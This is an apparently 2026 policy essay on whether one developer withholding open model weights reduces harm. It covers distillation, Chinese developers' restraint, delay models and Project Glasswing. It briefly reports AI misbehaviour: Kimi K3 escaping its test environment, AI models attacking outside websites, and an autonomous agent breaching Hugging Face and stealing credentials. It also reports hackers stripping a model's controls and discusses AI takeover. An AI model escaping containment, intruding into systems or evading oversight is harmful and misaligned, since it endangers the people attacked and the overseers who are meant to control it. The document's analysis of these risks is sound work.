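Baidu reversed its policy 25 days after R1 came out. That month, its chief executive, Robin Li, told investors that DeepSeek had shown how much opening the best models can help adoption. Baidu probably wouldn't have reversed its policy then without R1.

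The evidence that a rival's release influenced OpenAI's is weaker. Eleven days after R1, Altman wrote that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it was not the company's highest priority. R1 very likely prompted the remark, but gpt-oss came out more than six months later, when other things had changed too. Taboga reads the American open-weight releases of that period as partly a response to DeepSeek, which seems fair.

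MiniMax and Z.ai were already publishing weights before R1, so they can't have learned to do so from it, though it may have persuaded them to publish larger models sooner. They had other reasons too, since both released their most advanced open models at the end of 2025 and soon afterwards announced plans to list their shares. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the attention DeepSeek got showed Chinese startups how open releases could attract investors and staff. The startups also had too few chips to serve many users while training their next models, and publishing weights lets other companies do the serving. Those reasons would still apply if Meta stopped publishing models.

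American policy shows a similar mixture. The government favoured open weights before DeepSeek released R1: in July 2024 a Commerce Department agency under President Biden advised against restricting them. Competition with China then gave officials a stronger reason to promote them. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan, which looks partly like a response to DeepSeek, encouraged developers to publish open models and presented them as a way to spread American standards abroad. Two weeks later, gpt-oss came out. The competition was still driving the debate in September 2026, when Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warned that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

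Companies that depend mainly on AI seem to feel this pressure most. Between 15 and 17 July 2026, around the release of Kimi K3, shares in Zhipu (Z.ai) fell 35.1 percent and shares in MiniMax fell 17.1 percent, Taboga reports. Alibaba and Tencent, which have large businesses besides AI, fell by less than 1.5 percent. Taboga does not treat the falls as a measure of Kimi K3's effect because other news also moved markets that week. Still, Z.ai had an obvious reason to respond, and it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August.

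Stocks fell when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, 11 days before anyone could download it. Investors knew the weights were coming, so the fall doesn't show how much of the threat came from open weights and how much from a strong new competitor. This matters for Meta because if it sells access to a strong model but withholds the weights, its rivals still have to respond, perhaps by publishing their own weights. That is a good way to undercut a closed product, as DeepSeek did with R1.

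Restraint could even make it more profitable for rivals to publish. Companies that want cheap models will keep looking for them after Meta withdraws. Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* reports that the bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools to Chinese open-weight models and cut its coding costs by 90 percent. If fewer developers publish strong models, each remaining publisher can expect more such customers. This effect is hard to document, since companies don't announce that they published a model because others hadn't.

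Large companies can change their release policies quickly, as Alibaba did in 2026. Early in the year it kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 closed. With Qwen 3.8 it went back to publishing the weights of its largest models and, according to Webster, followed Moonshot in asking outside companies that serve the model for a share of their revenue. In November it closed its largest model again. Alibaba was clearly watching Moonshot, so it looks wrong to assume that each rival's release policy is fixed. But Alibaba copied Moonshot's business terms, and Moonshot's example did not keep Alibaba publishing its largest models for long.

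### Distillation

Distillation lets rivals learn from a model without having its weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for this purpose. It also said that when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within a day. The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still copying American models.

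These accusations come from competitors who would benefit from tighter rules, and outsiders can't inspect the records behind them. In a *Nature* paper, DeepSeek had already denied distilling OpenAI's models, tech360.tv reports. But it acknowledged that the web pages it trained on contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. A developer can therefore pick up some of a rival's work unintentionally, because users post it online.

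DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to teach its six smaller models to reason more like R1. The 16 million exchanges Anthropic counted could therefore have taught the Chinese models a lot, if that count is right and the exchanges were useful. How much those models gained is still unclear, and Taboga treats the effectiveness and cost of distillation as unresolved.

Whether restraint by closed developers would slow open ones depends on what the closed developers withhold. Anthropic and OpenAI already keep their weights private, and the alleged copying happened anyway, through ordinary paid access. Limiting who can use a model is more likely to work. Anthropic has offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so a rival would find it much harder to collect that model's answers about hacking. Open models' weak results at attacking browsers would be consistent with this, though their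 makers may just have had fewer chips or less expertise.

Publishing weights removes nearly every obstacle to distillation. A copier needs no account that the developer could close, and can see the probability the model gives to each possible next word, which reveals more than the finished answer. Since Llama 3.1, in July 2024, Meta's licence has also let developers use Llama's answers to improve other language models, which its earlier terms did not allow. Meta could deny rivals this help by withholding a model completely. How much that matters depends on whether Meta's model is ahead of anything else they could copy, and at the end of 2026 a rival would probably rather copy Claude or GPT.

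American restraint also depends on Chinese progress. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. Several people in Washington told Qian that the United States should restrict chips and distillation further to gain a large enough lead to feel comfortable slowing down, but none of them could say how large that lead would need to be.

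### Why Chinese developers became more careful

Between 24 October and 3 December 2026, Moonshot and Tencent reduced their new models' hacking abilities, Alibaba kept its flagship closed, and DeepSeek announced conditions for withholding weights. If they were copying American companies, one developer's restraint can spread. They could also have been responding to the Chinese government, protecting their sales, or worrying about what people would do with their models.

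Tencent and Moonshot probably weren't copying each other. Tencent released Hy4 only 11 days after Moonshot announced its restrictions, which is too little time to filter the training data and retrain a model. More likely, something else influenced both companies, or they had similar worries at about the same time.

Beijing's draft export restrictions are an obvious possible reason for Moonshot's filtering, but they can't have been the original reason unless Moonshot knew about them before they were published. The Ministry of Commerce published the draft on 16 October, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026). Moonshot announced its filtered model only eight days later and had also trained a similar version without the filtering, so it must have started before the draft came out.

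In September 2025 the Chinese government published a new version of its AI safety framework, which warned that opening models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, calls the framework the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. In July 2026, Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts thought regulation might change soon. That same month, however, President Xi Jinping called in one speech for both openness and better measures against loss of control. Webster points out that Beijing could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and evidently didn't consider their risks unacceptable.

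Moonshot and Tencent described filtering out only material about hacking, the main danger in the ministry's draft, which fits the government explanation well. DeepSeek's broader policy covers four risk areas that are nearly the same as the four "systemic risks" in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so DeepSeek may have had European regulators in mind too.

American companies had been restricting their most capable hacking models for months before the Chinese companies acted. People may also have carried ideas between the two countries, since Tencent's Yao Shunyu used to work at OpenAI. The Chinese companies' silence about American influence is weak evidence for or against it, because they would have had little reason to credit an American example. Clubic's *Craintes sur l'IA* reports that as late as September, Beijing was accusing Anthropic of alarmism meant to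 push Chinese companies out of the race.

Several Chinese experts told Webster that American companies will probably run into new dangers first because their models are ahead, and that officials in Beijing may count on having time to react. On this account, Chinese companies and officials learn mainly from American accidents. Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports that summer that their models had attacked outside websites may have influenced them more than any example of restraint. An American company could influence its Chinese rivals by publishing what went wrong, even if it never withheld a model.

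Commercial interest best explains Alibaba's decisions. Webster thinks it was the most likely reason for closing the top Qwen 3.6 model, because Alibaba sells cloud services and gains when customers can only get a model through it. If danger had been the main concern, Alibaba probably would not have reopened its largest models with Qwen 3.8, a later and presumably more capable release. By 4 December it had also published the weights of a smaller Qwen4 model, according to TechNode. Commercial interest explains Moonshot's and Tencent's decisions less well, since both gave away their weights and made their models less useful to paying security teams.

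DeepSeek is in between. In describing its training methods, it says that it publishes all its model weights, and it presents this as a commitment. Inc. Russia notes that if DeepSeek starts to withhold its strongest models, business customers may come to depend on its cloud service. But the December policy hasn't closed any model yet, and a company that only wanted to sell more access could have stopped publishing without creating an ethics committee. A cynic could reply that the committee gives DeepSeek a respectable reason to stop later.

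There were also good reasons for real fear, such as Kimi K3's escape from its British test environment and CrowdStrike's report on hackers who used a DeepSeek model. Webster adds that a cyber disaster traced to a Chinese model could bring China the kind of blame it faced over Covid. A company can worry about both the victims and the blame, and either worry would lead it to filter out the same material.

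The history of American models is similarly ambiguous. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse, and from GPT-3 onward much of the industry kept its weights private. Björkegren reports that some observers noticed the secrecy began just as the models became commercially valuable, so it may not show restraint spreading from one company to others.

The evidence can't distinguish between these explanations, because the four companies acted within six weeks of one another, after the same summer of accidents and under the same government. None of the four has published the discussions behind its decision, and any of these reasons would probably have led to the same announcement. If Beijing dropped the export restrictions and Moonshot kept filtering, government pressure would look less important. If American companies opened up their hacking models and Chinese ones did the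 same a few months later, the American example would look more important. There is also no clear case yet of one developer withholding weights because another open-weight developer had done so, which is the kind of influence Meta would need to have.

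## What is gained if dangerous weights come out a few months later?

Suppose Alibaba will publish a comparable model whatever Meta does, but four months later than Meta would have. Meta's restraint then delays the public release of such weights by four months. People who call that restraint futile are assuming the delay has no value.

The value of a few months' delay depends partly on how much harm the weights would do in a year. Greenblatt's *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, posted soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, gives a rough figure for biology. He estimates that open-weight models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, compared with a world in which only well-guarded closed models had that ability. At that rate, a four-month delay would prevent about 33,000 expected deaths.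 Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a huge disaster. He thinks such models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like Covid, which killed about 30 million people, by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. A rise of exactly 0.1 points gives 30,000 deaths a year, so 100,000 is a loose figure, and he says it is quite uncertain.

Multiplying a yearly harm by the length of a delay assumes that the delay removes harm and doesn't just postpone it. Suppose all DNA suppliers will screen their orders for dangerous sequences by January 2029, closing the easiest route to a weapon. If Meta publishes in January 2027, attackers have 24 months. If Meta holds back and Alibaba publishes that May, they have 20, so the delay removes four months of danger. But suppose governments require screening only two years after the weights come out, because nobody takes the threat seriously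 before the release. Attackers then get 24 months either way, and Meta's restraint only postpones them. The value of a delay therefore depends heavily on whether defenders start work before the release or wait for it.

### Leaders and followers

A developer acting alone can delay public access to a dangerous capability only if it would have been the first to publish. Suppose five developers will each have an open-weight model that lets a novice break into hospital networks, and the models will be ready in January, March, April, August and September. Withholding only the January model would delay public access until March, while withholding only one of the later models would still leave the capability public in January.

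| Who holds back | When the public gets the ability | Months gained |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | January | 0 |
| The January developer | March | 2 |
| The April developer | January | 0 |
| The January and March developers | April | 3 |
| The January, March and April developers | August | 7 |

The April developer achieves nothing by holding back alone, unless its model is easier to run or misuse than the ones already out. If the two developers ahead of it are already holding back, its restraint adds four months of delay, more than either of theirs did.

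The lead also shrinks as more companies approach the same level. If *n* developers' release dates fall at random within a year, the average gap between the first and second releases is 12/(*n* + 1) months. That is four months for two developers and two months for five, roughly the number near the open frontier at the end of 2026. Real release dates aren't random, but the gap still shrinks as more developers are added. Amazon's Ergo, for example, came out four weeks after Kimi K3.1 Pro.

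Companies also keep unreleased models secret, so a developer usually doesn't know whether it is in the position of the January developer or the April one. But it can see which weights are already public. If its model would be clearly more dangerous than all of them, it is probably the leader for that danger, even if it expects rivals to release comparable models soon.

Defenders may have some warning before dangerous weights come out, because closed models usually reach a dangerous ability months before open ones do. British testers put the lag at four to seven months for hacking. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this interval an adaptation buffer, a limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. She doesn't think anyone can stretch it indefinitely, because the cost of reproducing a given ability falls so fast.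 A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. But she favours modest delays. If the lag is five months and an open-weight leader waits another four, defenders have nine months instead of five.

### Who waits, and for how long?

Some groups don't have to wait for the next public release. A spy agency might steal the withheld weights, and a criminal group might buy access to a closed model through an intermediary. The preprint *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) works out the effects of withholding weights when some groups find substitutes faster than others.

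Commey gives each group a rate, λ, at which its members find an adequate substitute while the developer holds back. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that someone still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). If the model is published, users without a substitute each gain useful capability *q*, and users who already have one gain nothing. The release therefore adds an average of *q*·e^(−λ*t*) per user to what the group would have had at time *t*.

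For illustration, Commey sets λ at 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, a scattered population that includes many small organisations and volunteer programmers. Casual misusers have almost no other route, so their rate is close to zero. The formula then gives these shares of *q*:

| Time since the decision | Sophisticated attackers | Defenders | Casual misusers |
|---|---|---|---|
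| 4 months | 73% | 79% | Nearly 100% |
| 6 months | 62% | 70% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 year | 39% | 50% | Nearly 100% |
| 2 years | 15% | 25% | Nearly 100% |

At six months, for example, a sophisticated attacker has a 38 percent chance of having found a substitute, so publishing the model adds 62 percent of *q*. Withholding it still denies that attacker a good deal, and denies defenders even more. After two years, withholding does little to hinder sophisticated attackers but still stops casual ones.

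The last column doesn't fit the case in the futility argument. Once Alibaba publishes comparable weights, casual misusers get them on the same day as everyone else, and after that Meta's release would add nothing for any group. Commey counts a competitor's release among the routes to a substitute, but assumes that each group finds its substitute independently, which rules out one release supplying them all. With a rival four months behind, the first row is a fair guide to what Meta's restraint achieves by the end of the wait, and the benefit is zero after that.

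### When holding back helps attackers

One of Commey's results sounds like an argument for publishing. Withholding gives sophisticated attackers an advantage over defenders in access to the capability if and only if the attackers find substitutes faster. Commey measures this by adding up the time each group can expect to have a substitute, counting later years for less at a discount rate ρ. The total is λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)), where λ is the rate at which the group finds substitutes. With ρ at 0.35, attackers get 2.09 discounted years and defenders get 1.90, an advantage of roughly two months.

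That gap is small, and it can reverse. If defenders find substitutes much faster than attackers (1.5 a year against 0.2), publishing adds 3.7 times as much capability for attackers as for defenders after one year. The result also depends on how much use each side gets out of the model. In another of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use out of the model, so publishing it adds slightly more for attackers (0.68 against 0.61).

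Commey also asks how fast attackers must find substitutes before publishing becomes the better choice overall. In a simplified version of the model there is a threshold:

λ* = ρθ/(1 − θ)

Here θ is the net loss to society from publishing the model if sophisticated attackers could never find a substitute, divided by the total harm those attackers would do with it. If the loss is half the harm, θ is 0.5 and λ* is 0.35 a year, so publishing is better if attackers would find a substitute in less than about 2.9 years on average. If θ is 0.9, perhaps because casual misuse would be serious, attackers would have to find one in less than four months on average for publishing to be better.

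At θ = 1 or above there is no threshold, and withholding is better however quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes. This can happen when casual misuse is severe or when the release risks an irreversible loss. Publishing can also be better at every speed of substitution if the ordinary benefits are large enough.

Commey says that the results about delay concern who has access, so they don't show that release is preferable. The ranking of policies also depends on casual misuse, on whether defenders turn access into protection, and on the permanence of a release. Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards did best in 44 percent of them, giving selected defenders early access in 31 percent, keeping the model closed in 18 percent, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7 percent. These shares aren't probabilities. When Commey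 widened the ranges of the inputs, keeping the model closed did best in 32 percent.

The model makes other strong assumptions. It assumes that someone who has searched for a substitute for a year is no closer to finding one than someone who began yesterday, and that a substitute is either adequate or useless. The basic version also assumes that everyone can use published weights at once, although Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3. Nobody has measured the rates. Commey warns against estimating them from the lag between releases, because a particular hospital or gang may not be able to use a comparable model as soon as it appears.

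### Letting defenders go first

A developer that delays can also let selected defenders use the model in the meantime, on its own servers, and publish the weights later. Commey calls this a defender-first window. It gives them a real head start only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the developer publishes. If defenders deploy at a rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the probability is

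μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the attackers' rate. Commey's illustrative μ is 2.5 a year, which means that defenders take almost five months on average. The probability is then about 50 percent for a four-month window, 60 percent for six months and 70 percent for a year. It never exceeds 72 percent, however long the window, because some attackers will always be quicker. With slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and quick attackers (λ = 4), a full year gives only an 11 percent chance.

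*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar view by a different method. It models each software flaw as a race in weekly rounds. An attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit, while a defender has to find it, write, test and ship a patch, and wait for users to install it. Each step has some chance of succeeding in a given week, and a better AI model raises that chance.

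Estimates for Anthropic's Mythos Preview show why the order of access matters. If both sides have the model, the attacker needs about seven weeks on average to get a working exploit for a flaw, and the defender needs about ten to ship a patch. If the defender has it but the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the exploit takes nearly twelve weeks, so the patch usually comes out first. Better models for everybody don't help the defender much, because both sides speed up and the defender still has more steps to complete.

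A developer that locks a model away gives defenders no head start over attackers, since defenders are stuck with the old model too. For a case with two flaws, Landolt and colleagues calculate that the best choice was to give defenders Mythos Preview 24 weeks before everyone else, which cut attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate release. With one flaw, and allowing for uncertainty in the estimates, the best head start was typically 12 weeks.

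The weekly chances are rough guesses by five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, based on benchmark results. Landolt and colleagues also assumed what each week of delay costs the developer, and they left out competition between developers. If a rival publishes comparable weights after four months, the window ends in week 17, after the 12-week plan is complete but before the 24-week plan is.

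### What defenders did with seven months

Anthropic gave defenders a head start in April 2026, when it began Project Glasswing and let about 50 partners use Mythos Preview. It never planned to publish the weights, but the partners faced the same task they would face before an open release.

Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

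The gap then grew. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that by early September Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 had reached its public ledger and only 202 had fixes. A later count by Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, put the totals at 37,966 findings and 217 fixes by 9 November (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Two more months of exclusive access produced nearly 12,000 new findings and 15 recorded fixes.

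The count of fixes must be incomplete, since Mozilla's 271 alone exceed it. Anthropic said in May that it was probably undercounting, because some maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it. Many findings may also be trivial or wrong. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complains that Anthropic won't release enough detail for outsiders to judge, and doubts that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right about that, attackers with other models were not as far behind as the programme assumed.

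The bottleneck for volunteer-run software seems to be people. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, told Infosecurity Magazine for *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* that its monthly security reports and enquiries had risen from about nine to roughly 70. Without more staff, four extra months would mostly add to the backlog of reports.

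Companies that repair their own code do much better. Anthropic says business customers used one of its publicly available models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. According to Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026), IBM and Red Hat jointly found and fixed over 400 unknown flaws in common Java libraries. They also adapted the fixes to the older versions that customers still run. The two companies didn't say how long the work took or how serious the flaws were.

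Four months can be enough to find and fix a single flaw. Landolt and colleagues take about nine weeks as the industry average for getting a fix installed. Allowing another two weeks to write the patch leaves about six weeks to find the flaw. Hospitals and water companies are often slower than average because they run old systems that they can't easily switch off. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, want governments to choose the most exposed organisations, pay for tools that fit their systems and send engineers to install them. They compare a delay without such work to China's "zero Covid" policy, which held the virus back for two years but left many elderly people without good protection when the policy ended.

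In biology, the useful work is different, and Toner, who says she isn't an expert, suggests DNA screening, disease monitoring, and stockpiles of protective equipment and broad-spectrum medicines. Four months might be enough to stockpile masks but is probably too short to develop a drug.

### How dangerous would the model have to be?

A few months matter if the harm they prevent is larger than what the delay costs users and the developer. Call the yearly death toll *H*, the delay *d* (in years), the value of preventing a death *V*, the cost of the delay *C*, and the share of harm that the delay removes for good *f*. Waiting is worthwhile when

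*H* > *C*/(*d* × *f* × *V*)

Greenblatt values each death at one to ten million dollars, a range that includes wider economic damage. If a four-month delay costs a billion dollars and prevents only a tenth of the harm while postponing the rest, the model would have to cause between 3,000 and 30,000 expected deaths a year to justify waiting. His figure of 100,000 is well above that range. If the rival were only a week behind and the cost stayed the same, the threshold would rise to between 52,000 and 520,000, though a week's delay would probably cost less.

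An ordinary increase in cybercrime might not justify a four-month delay. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander argues that people should spend political effort on preventing a danger in advance only if waiting for the first small disaster would be too late. He doesn't think hacking qualifies, because some companies would lose billions and panicked governments would restrict open weights long before the internet stopped working. He thinks biological terrorism is similar. Most attempts kill nobody, and he expects AI to double attackers' effectiveness before it multiplies it a thousandfold, so there should be a small attack to learn from. But he is discussing whether to campaign for a ban, which takes much more effort than one company's decision to wait.

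His argument is weaker for open weights than for closed models in one respect. After the first attack, a government can stop the next release, but the copies that made the attack possible stay in circulation. His approach is safe only if the models already published by then are at most mildly dangerous.

Alexander and Greenblatt disagree mainly about whether small attacks will come first. Greenblatt attributes most of the deaths to a rare pandemic, which could happen without a string of failed attempts first. Alexander concedes that attacks may be so rare, and progress so fast, that nobody tries one during the mild period. If Greenblatt's 100,000 deaths all came from pandemics the size of Covid, a four-month delay would have about a 1 in 900 chance of preventing one. A developer that waited would almost certainly never see the benefit, and its critics could always say that nothing would have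 happened anyway.

A commentator in AI Frontiers objects to basing restrictions on numbers like these and wants evidence that meets a minimum level of confidence. This is a fair demand for a law that binds everyone for years. It is less convincing against a developer that wants to wait four months, because the developer can still publish if further tests are reassuring but can't withdraw weights it has already published if the results are alarming.

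Greenblatt doesn't campaign against publishing models capable enough to help amateurs make biological weapons. He puts the chance of an AI takeover, in which humans permanently lose control to AI systems, at roughly 30 percent. Open weights make the public more aware of AI's dangers and let outside researchers study how to prevent a takeover, and he thinks these benefits probably outweigh even 100,000 deaths a year. On that view, a four-month delay also postpones useful research. He doesn't advocate publishing such models either, and says it would be an aggressive step for a company to take by itself.

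He expects open release to become harmful on balance once models can speed up AI research substantially (perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast) or can survive and copy themselves without human help. Alexander agrees that takeover is the danger people shouldn't wait to see before acting, because a capable system would hide its intentions until it was ready. But he thinks preparing for it could take years of research, so a few months would help only if researchers were already close to a solution. Toner developed the idea of adaptation buffers to deal with criminals and terrorists who have better tools, a problem societies have faced many times. She is much less confident that people could adapt to machines more capable than themselves.

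## What is lost when one developer holds back alone?

The estimate that a four-month delay costs a billion dollars was only an assumption. In the summer of 2026, opponents of restraint argued at length that the real cost is higher and that much of it falls on users, defenders and researchers.

In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published on 10 August, Zuckerberg proposes "balance of power as the foundation of safety". He rejects the idea that AI is so dangerous that only a few institutions should control it, because trusting an absolute power to be kind has gone badly in the past. According to Il Giornale's *Zuckerberg*, he also wants the United States and its allies to lead in open models, which he expects to make up a large share of the world's AI use. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) quotes his warning that a policy slowing American releases "even by a month" could let foreign models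 race ahead.

More than 200 companies and other organisations, including Meta, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed Microsoft's open letter of 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The signatories argue that open weights keep customers from being locked into one provider, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They concede that modified weights are hard to trace or reverse, but think that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". *Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, adds that users go elsewhere whenever America makes its models harder to get. It predicts that developers in Jakarta or Nairobi will use whatever is available, which is increasingly Chinese.

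These writers mostly oppose government restrictions. A law would bind every American developer at once, but if one firm holds back alone, its rivals' models are still available, so some of the losses these writers describe would be smaller.

### Do users leave?

Meta is a poor test of what is lost when one developer holds back alone. It began to keep its best models private at about the time it lost its lead, but developers would have had good reason to leave even if it had stayed fully open. Llama 4, whose weights were public, had already disappointed people, and OT (2026), a Greek business news site, reports that the model's reception led Meta to change strategy. Qwen overtook Llama in downloads a few months later.

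Price is just as hard to set aside. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, while R Street puts its price at a fifth of the leading American models'. Constellation Research's *Anthropic* reports that companies troubled by high token costs are looking more at open models. These models are cheap partly because they are open, since any cloud company can serve published weights and undercut the others. Even perfect traffic figures might therefore not separate the effect of price from that of openness.

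The US government unintentionally ran something close to an experiment on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department shut down access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over cyber risks. Both models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days. R Street thinks this gave Chinese developers a boost, but offers no usage figures. Z.ai also released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, according to CAISI (2026), so any rise in traffic to Chinese models that month could reflect a good, cheap new model. A better test would be whether Anthropic's customers came back. Losing a service it already depends on is also worse for a business than never getting the weights of a new model.

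A model called Ox Alpha became popular on OpenRouter before Z.ai confirmed that it had made the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it was GLM-5.3 Flash and that Z.ai released the weights with the confirmation. Early users had no weights to download, so they must have come for the quality or the price. This suggests that a developer could withhold weights and still keep many customers if its hosted model were good and cheap, though it would lose those who must run a model on their own machines.

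### What Hugging Face gained

Hugging Face's experience in July is the best evidence that open weights help defenders. An autonomous AI agent got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company then had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

Hugging Face first sent the log to leading models through commercial APIs. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The providers' filters blocked the requests, because attack commands look the same whether an attacker or an investigator submits them. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure and did in hours work that would usually take days. The attacker's data, including the credentials it contained, never left the company's systems.

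Hugging Face didn't report trying another open model, so nobody knows how much worse it would have done with one of Alibaba's. It said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Providers can make exceptions for defenders, and OpenAI and Anthropic already let registered organisations use their most cyber-capable models. But a company that discovers a break-in may not have registered beforehand, and it may not want to send stolen passwords to anyone else. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose a capable model that they can run themselves and have it ready before an attack.

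The attackers turned out to be OpenAI's own models, so closed weights did not prevent this incident. GLM-5.2 is useful to attackers too. CAISI found that its safeguards allow it to help develop exploits, and R Street says that hackers on Russian-language platforms discussed how to remove its controls.

If Meta had withheld a model as good as GLM-5.2 that July, Hugging Face could still have used GLM-5.2. People who argue that restraint is futile because substitutes exist assume that attackers can easily switch to a rival's model. Most defenders could then switch too, so restraint would do them little harm unless the substitutes serve attackers better.

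If Meta holds back alone and every good substitute is Chinese, its restraint could leave some American organisations with weaker tools while hardly affecting attackers. A bank or government agency may refuse to run a Chinese model, whereas a criminal doesn't care where a model comes from. Nobody seems to have measured this loss.

R Street cites Anthropic's decision to limit Mythos Preview to selected partners. The security firms Vidoc and Aisle then got comparable results on the same software by coordinating several older open models. R Street concludes that a company can control a model but not a capability. If so, defenders outside Anthropic's programme lost little by not having Mythos. But the comparison may overstate the older models' ability, because Anthropic had already announced which programs contained flaws, and flaws are easier to find when they are known to exist.

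### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei replied to the letter on Anthropic's website on 27 July. He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition in at least some uses. He called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposed banning American businesses from using open models, since bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

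He disagrees with the signatories about the most capable models. They think broad access helps defenders, and he thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, he worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years. His example of defence is Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme to develop Covid vaccines. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, who doubts that hospitals can keep up with ransomware gangs, concludes that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", The Next Web reports.

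The Hugging Face case doesn't settle this disagreement. A good model could help a defender read a log faster, but no model would make it possible to vaccinate a population in an afternoon. Amodei wants such questions settled by tests before release, not by either side's assumptions.

He wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and says they would have to be global to work. He doesn't ask any company to hold back alone, but his point about biology also matters to a developer deciding for itself. If a model would help attackers within weeks and defenders only after years, the defenders lose little when the developer withholds it.

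### Research that needs weights

Some safety research is impossible without weights. Researchers need them to study what happens inside a model while it answers, or to test whether further training can undo its safeguards. OpenAI's staff could have tried to remove the refusals from any of the company's models, but outsiders can fully repeat that work only on gpt-oss, because its weights are public. The commentator in AI Frontiers adds that auditors with access to the underlying model can look for hidden faults, such as a tendency to insert security holes into the code it writes.

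Other work, such as Far.ai's search for jailbreaks, needs only ordinary access, though a provider's safeguards can hinder it, as SaferAI found with Claude.

When one developer withholds a model, researchers can still study other open models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro or Muse Spark Open. They lose most when the withheld model can do something that no open model can, which is also when publishing it is most dangerous. The developer could let selected researchers examine the weights on its own servers, though it would be deciding who can scrutinize its model. Sending copies to researchers is riskier because the copies can leak, as the first Llama's weights did.

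### Influence and concentration

Publishing can spread a developer's safety choices. If Meta removed material about pathogens before training a model, everyone who built on the weights would start with a model that had never been trained on it. If Meta published nothing, more of them would start from GLM-5.2, whose safeguards block fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models CAISI compared it with. This is a good reason to publish a model without dangerous biological abilities, but a poor reason to publish one that has them, since Meta has little influence over what people do with weights they have already downloaded.

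Zuckerberg's warning about a month's delay also looks exaggerated for a single model. Meta released the weights of its most advanced model more than nine weeks after promising to, and could still claim to have the most capable American open-weight model. A law that delayed every American release might matter more, because users would have no American alternative.

If only one company held back, power wouldn't become much more concentrated, because four of the about five developers near the open frontier would remain. But if that company were Meta, Amazon would be the only American developer left among them. R Street notes that Beijing may restrict overseas access to China's best models, and if it did, the world's users would lose much more from Meta's withdrawal.

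Zuckerberg's objection is stronger against many companies holding back at once. The commentator in AI Frontiers saw American developers converging on publishing weaker models and charging for their best ones, which would leave everyone else renting tools from a few companies. Small losses of openness can add up, just as small increases in risk can, even if no single decision matters much. A developer that counts only the harm its own release would add, and ignores its contribution to cumulative risk, should also ignore how its restraint contributes to concentration.

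Open weights don't fully disperse power either. Most people can't run the largest models and will use them through a company's servers. Zuckerberg plans to offer free versions of Meta's tools to billions of people and auction computing power to those who want more. Someone who lets Meta's agent manage their health and finances depends on Meta, even if the weights are public.

### Who profits from each position

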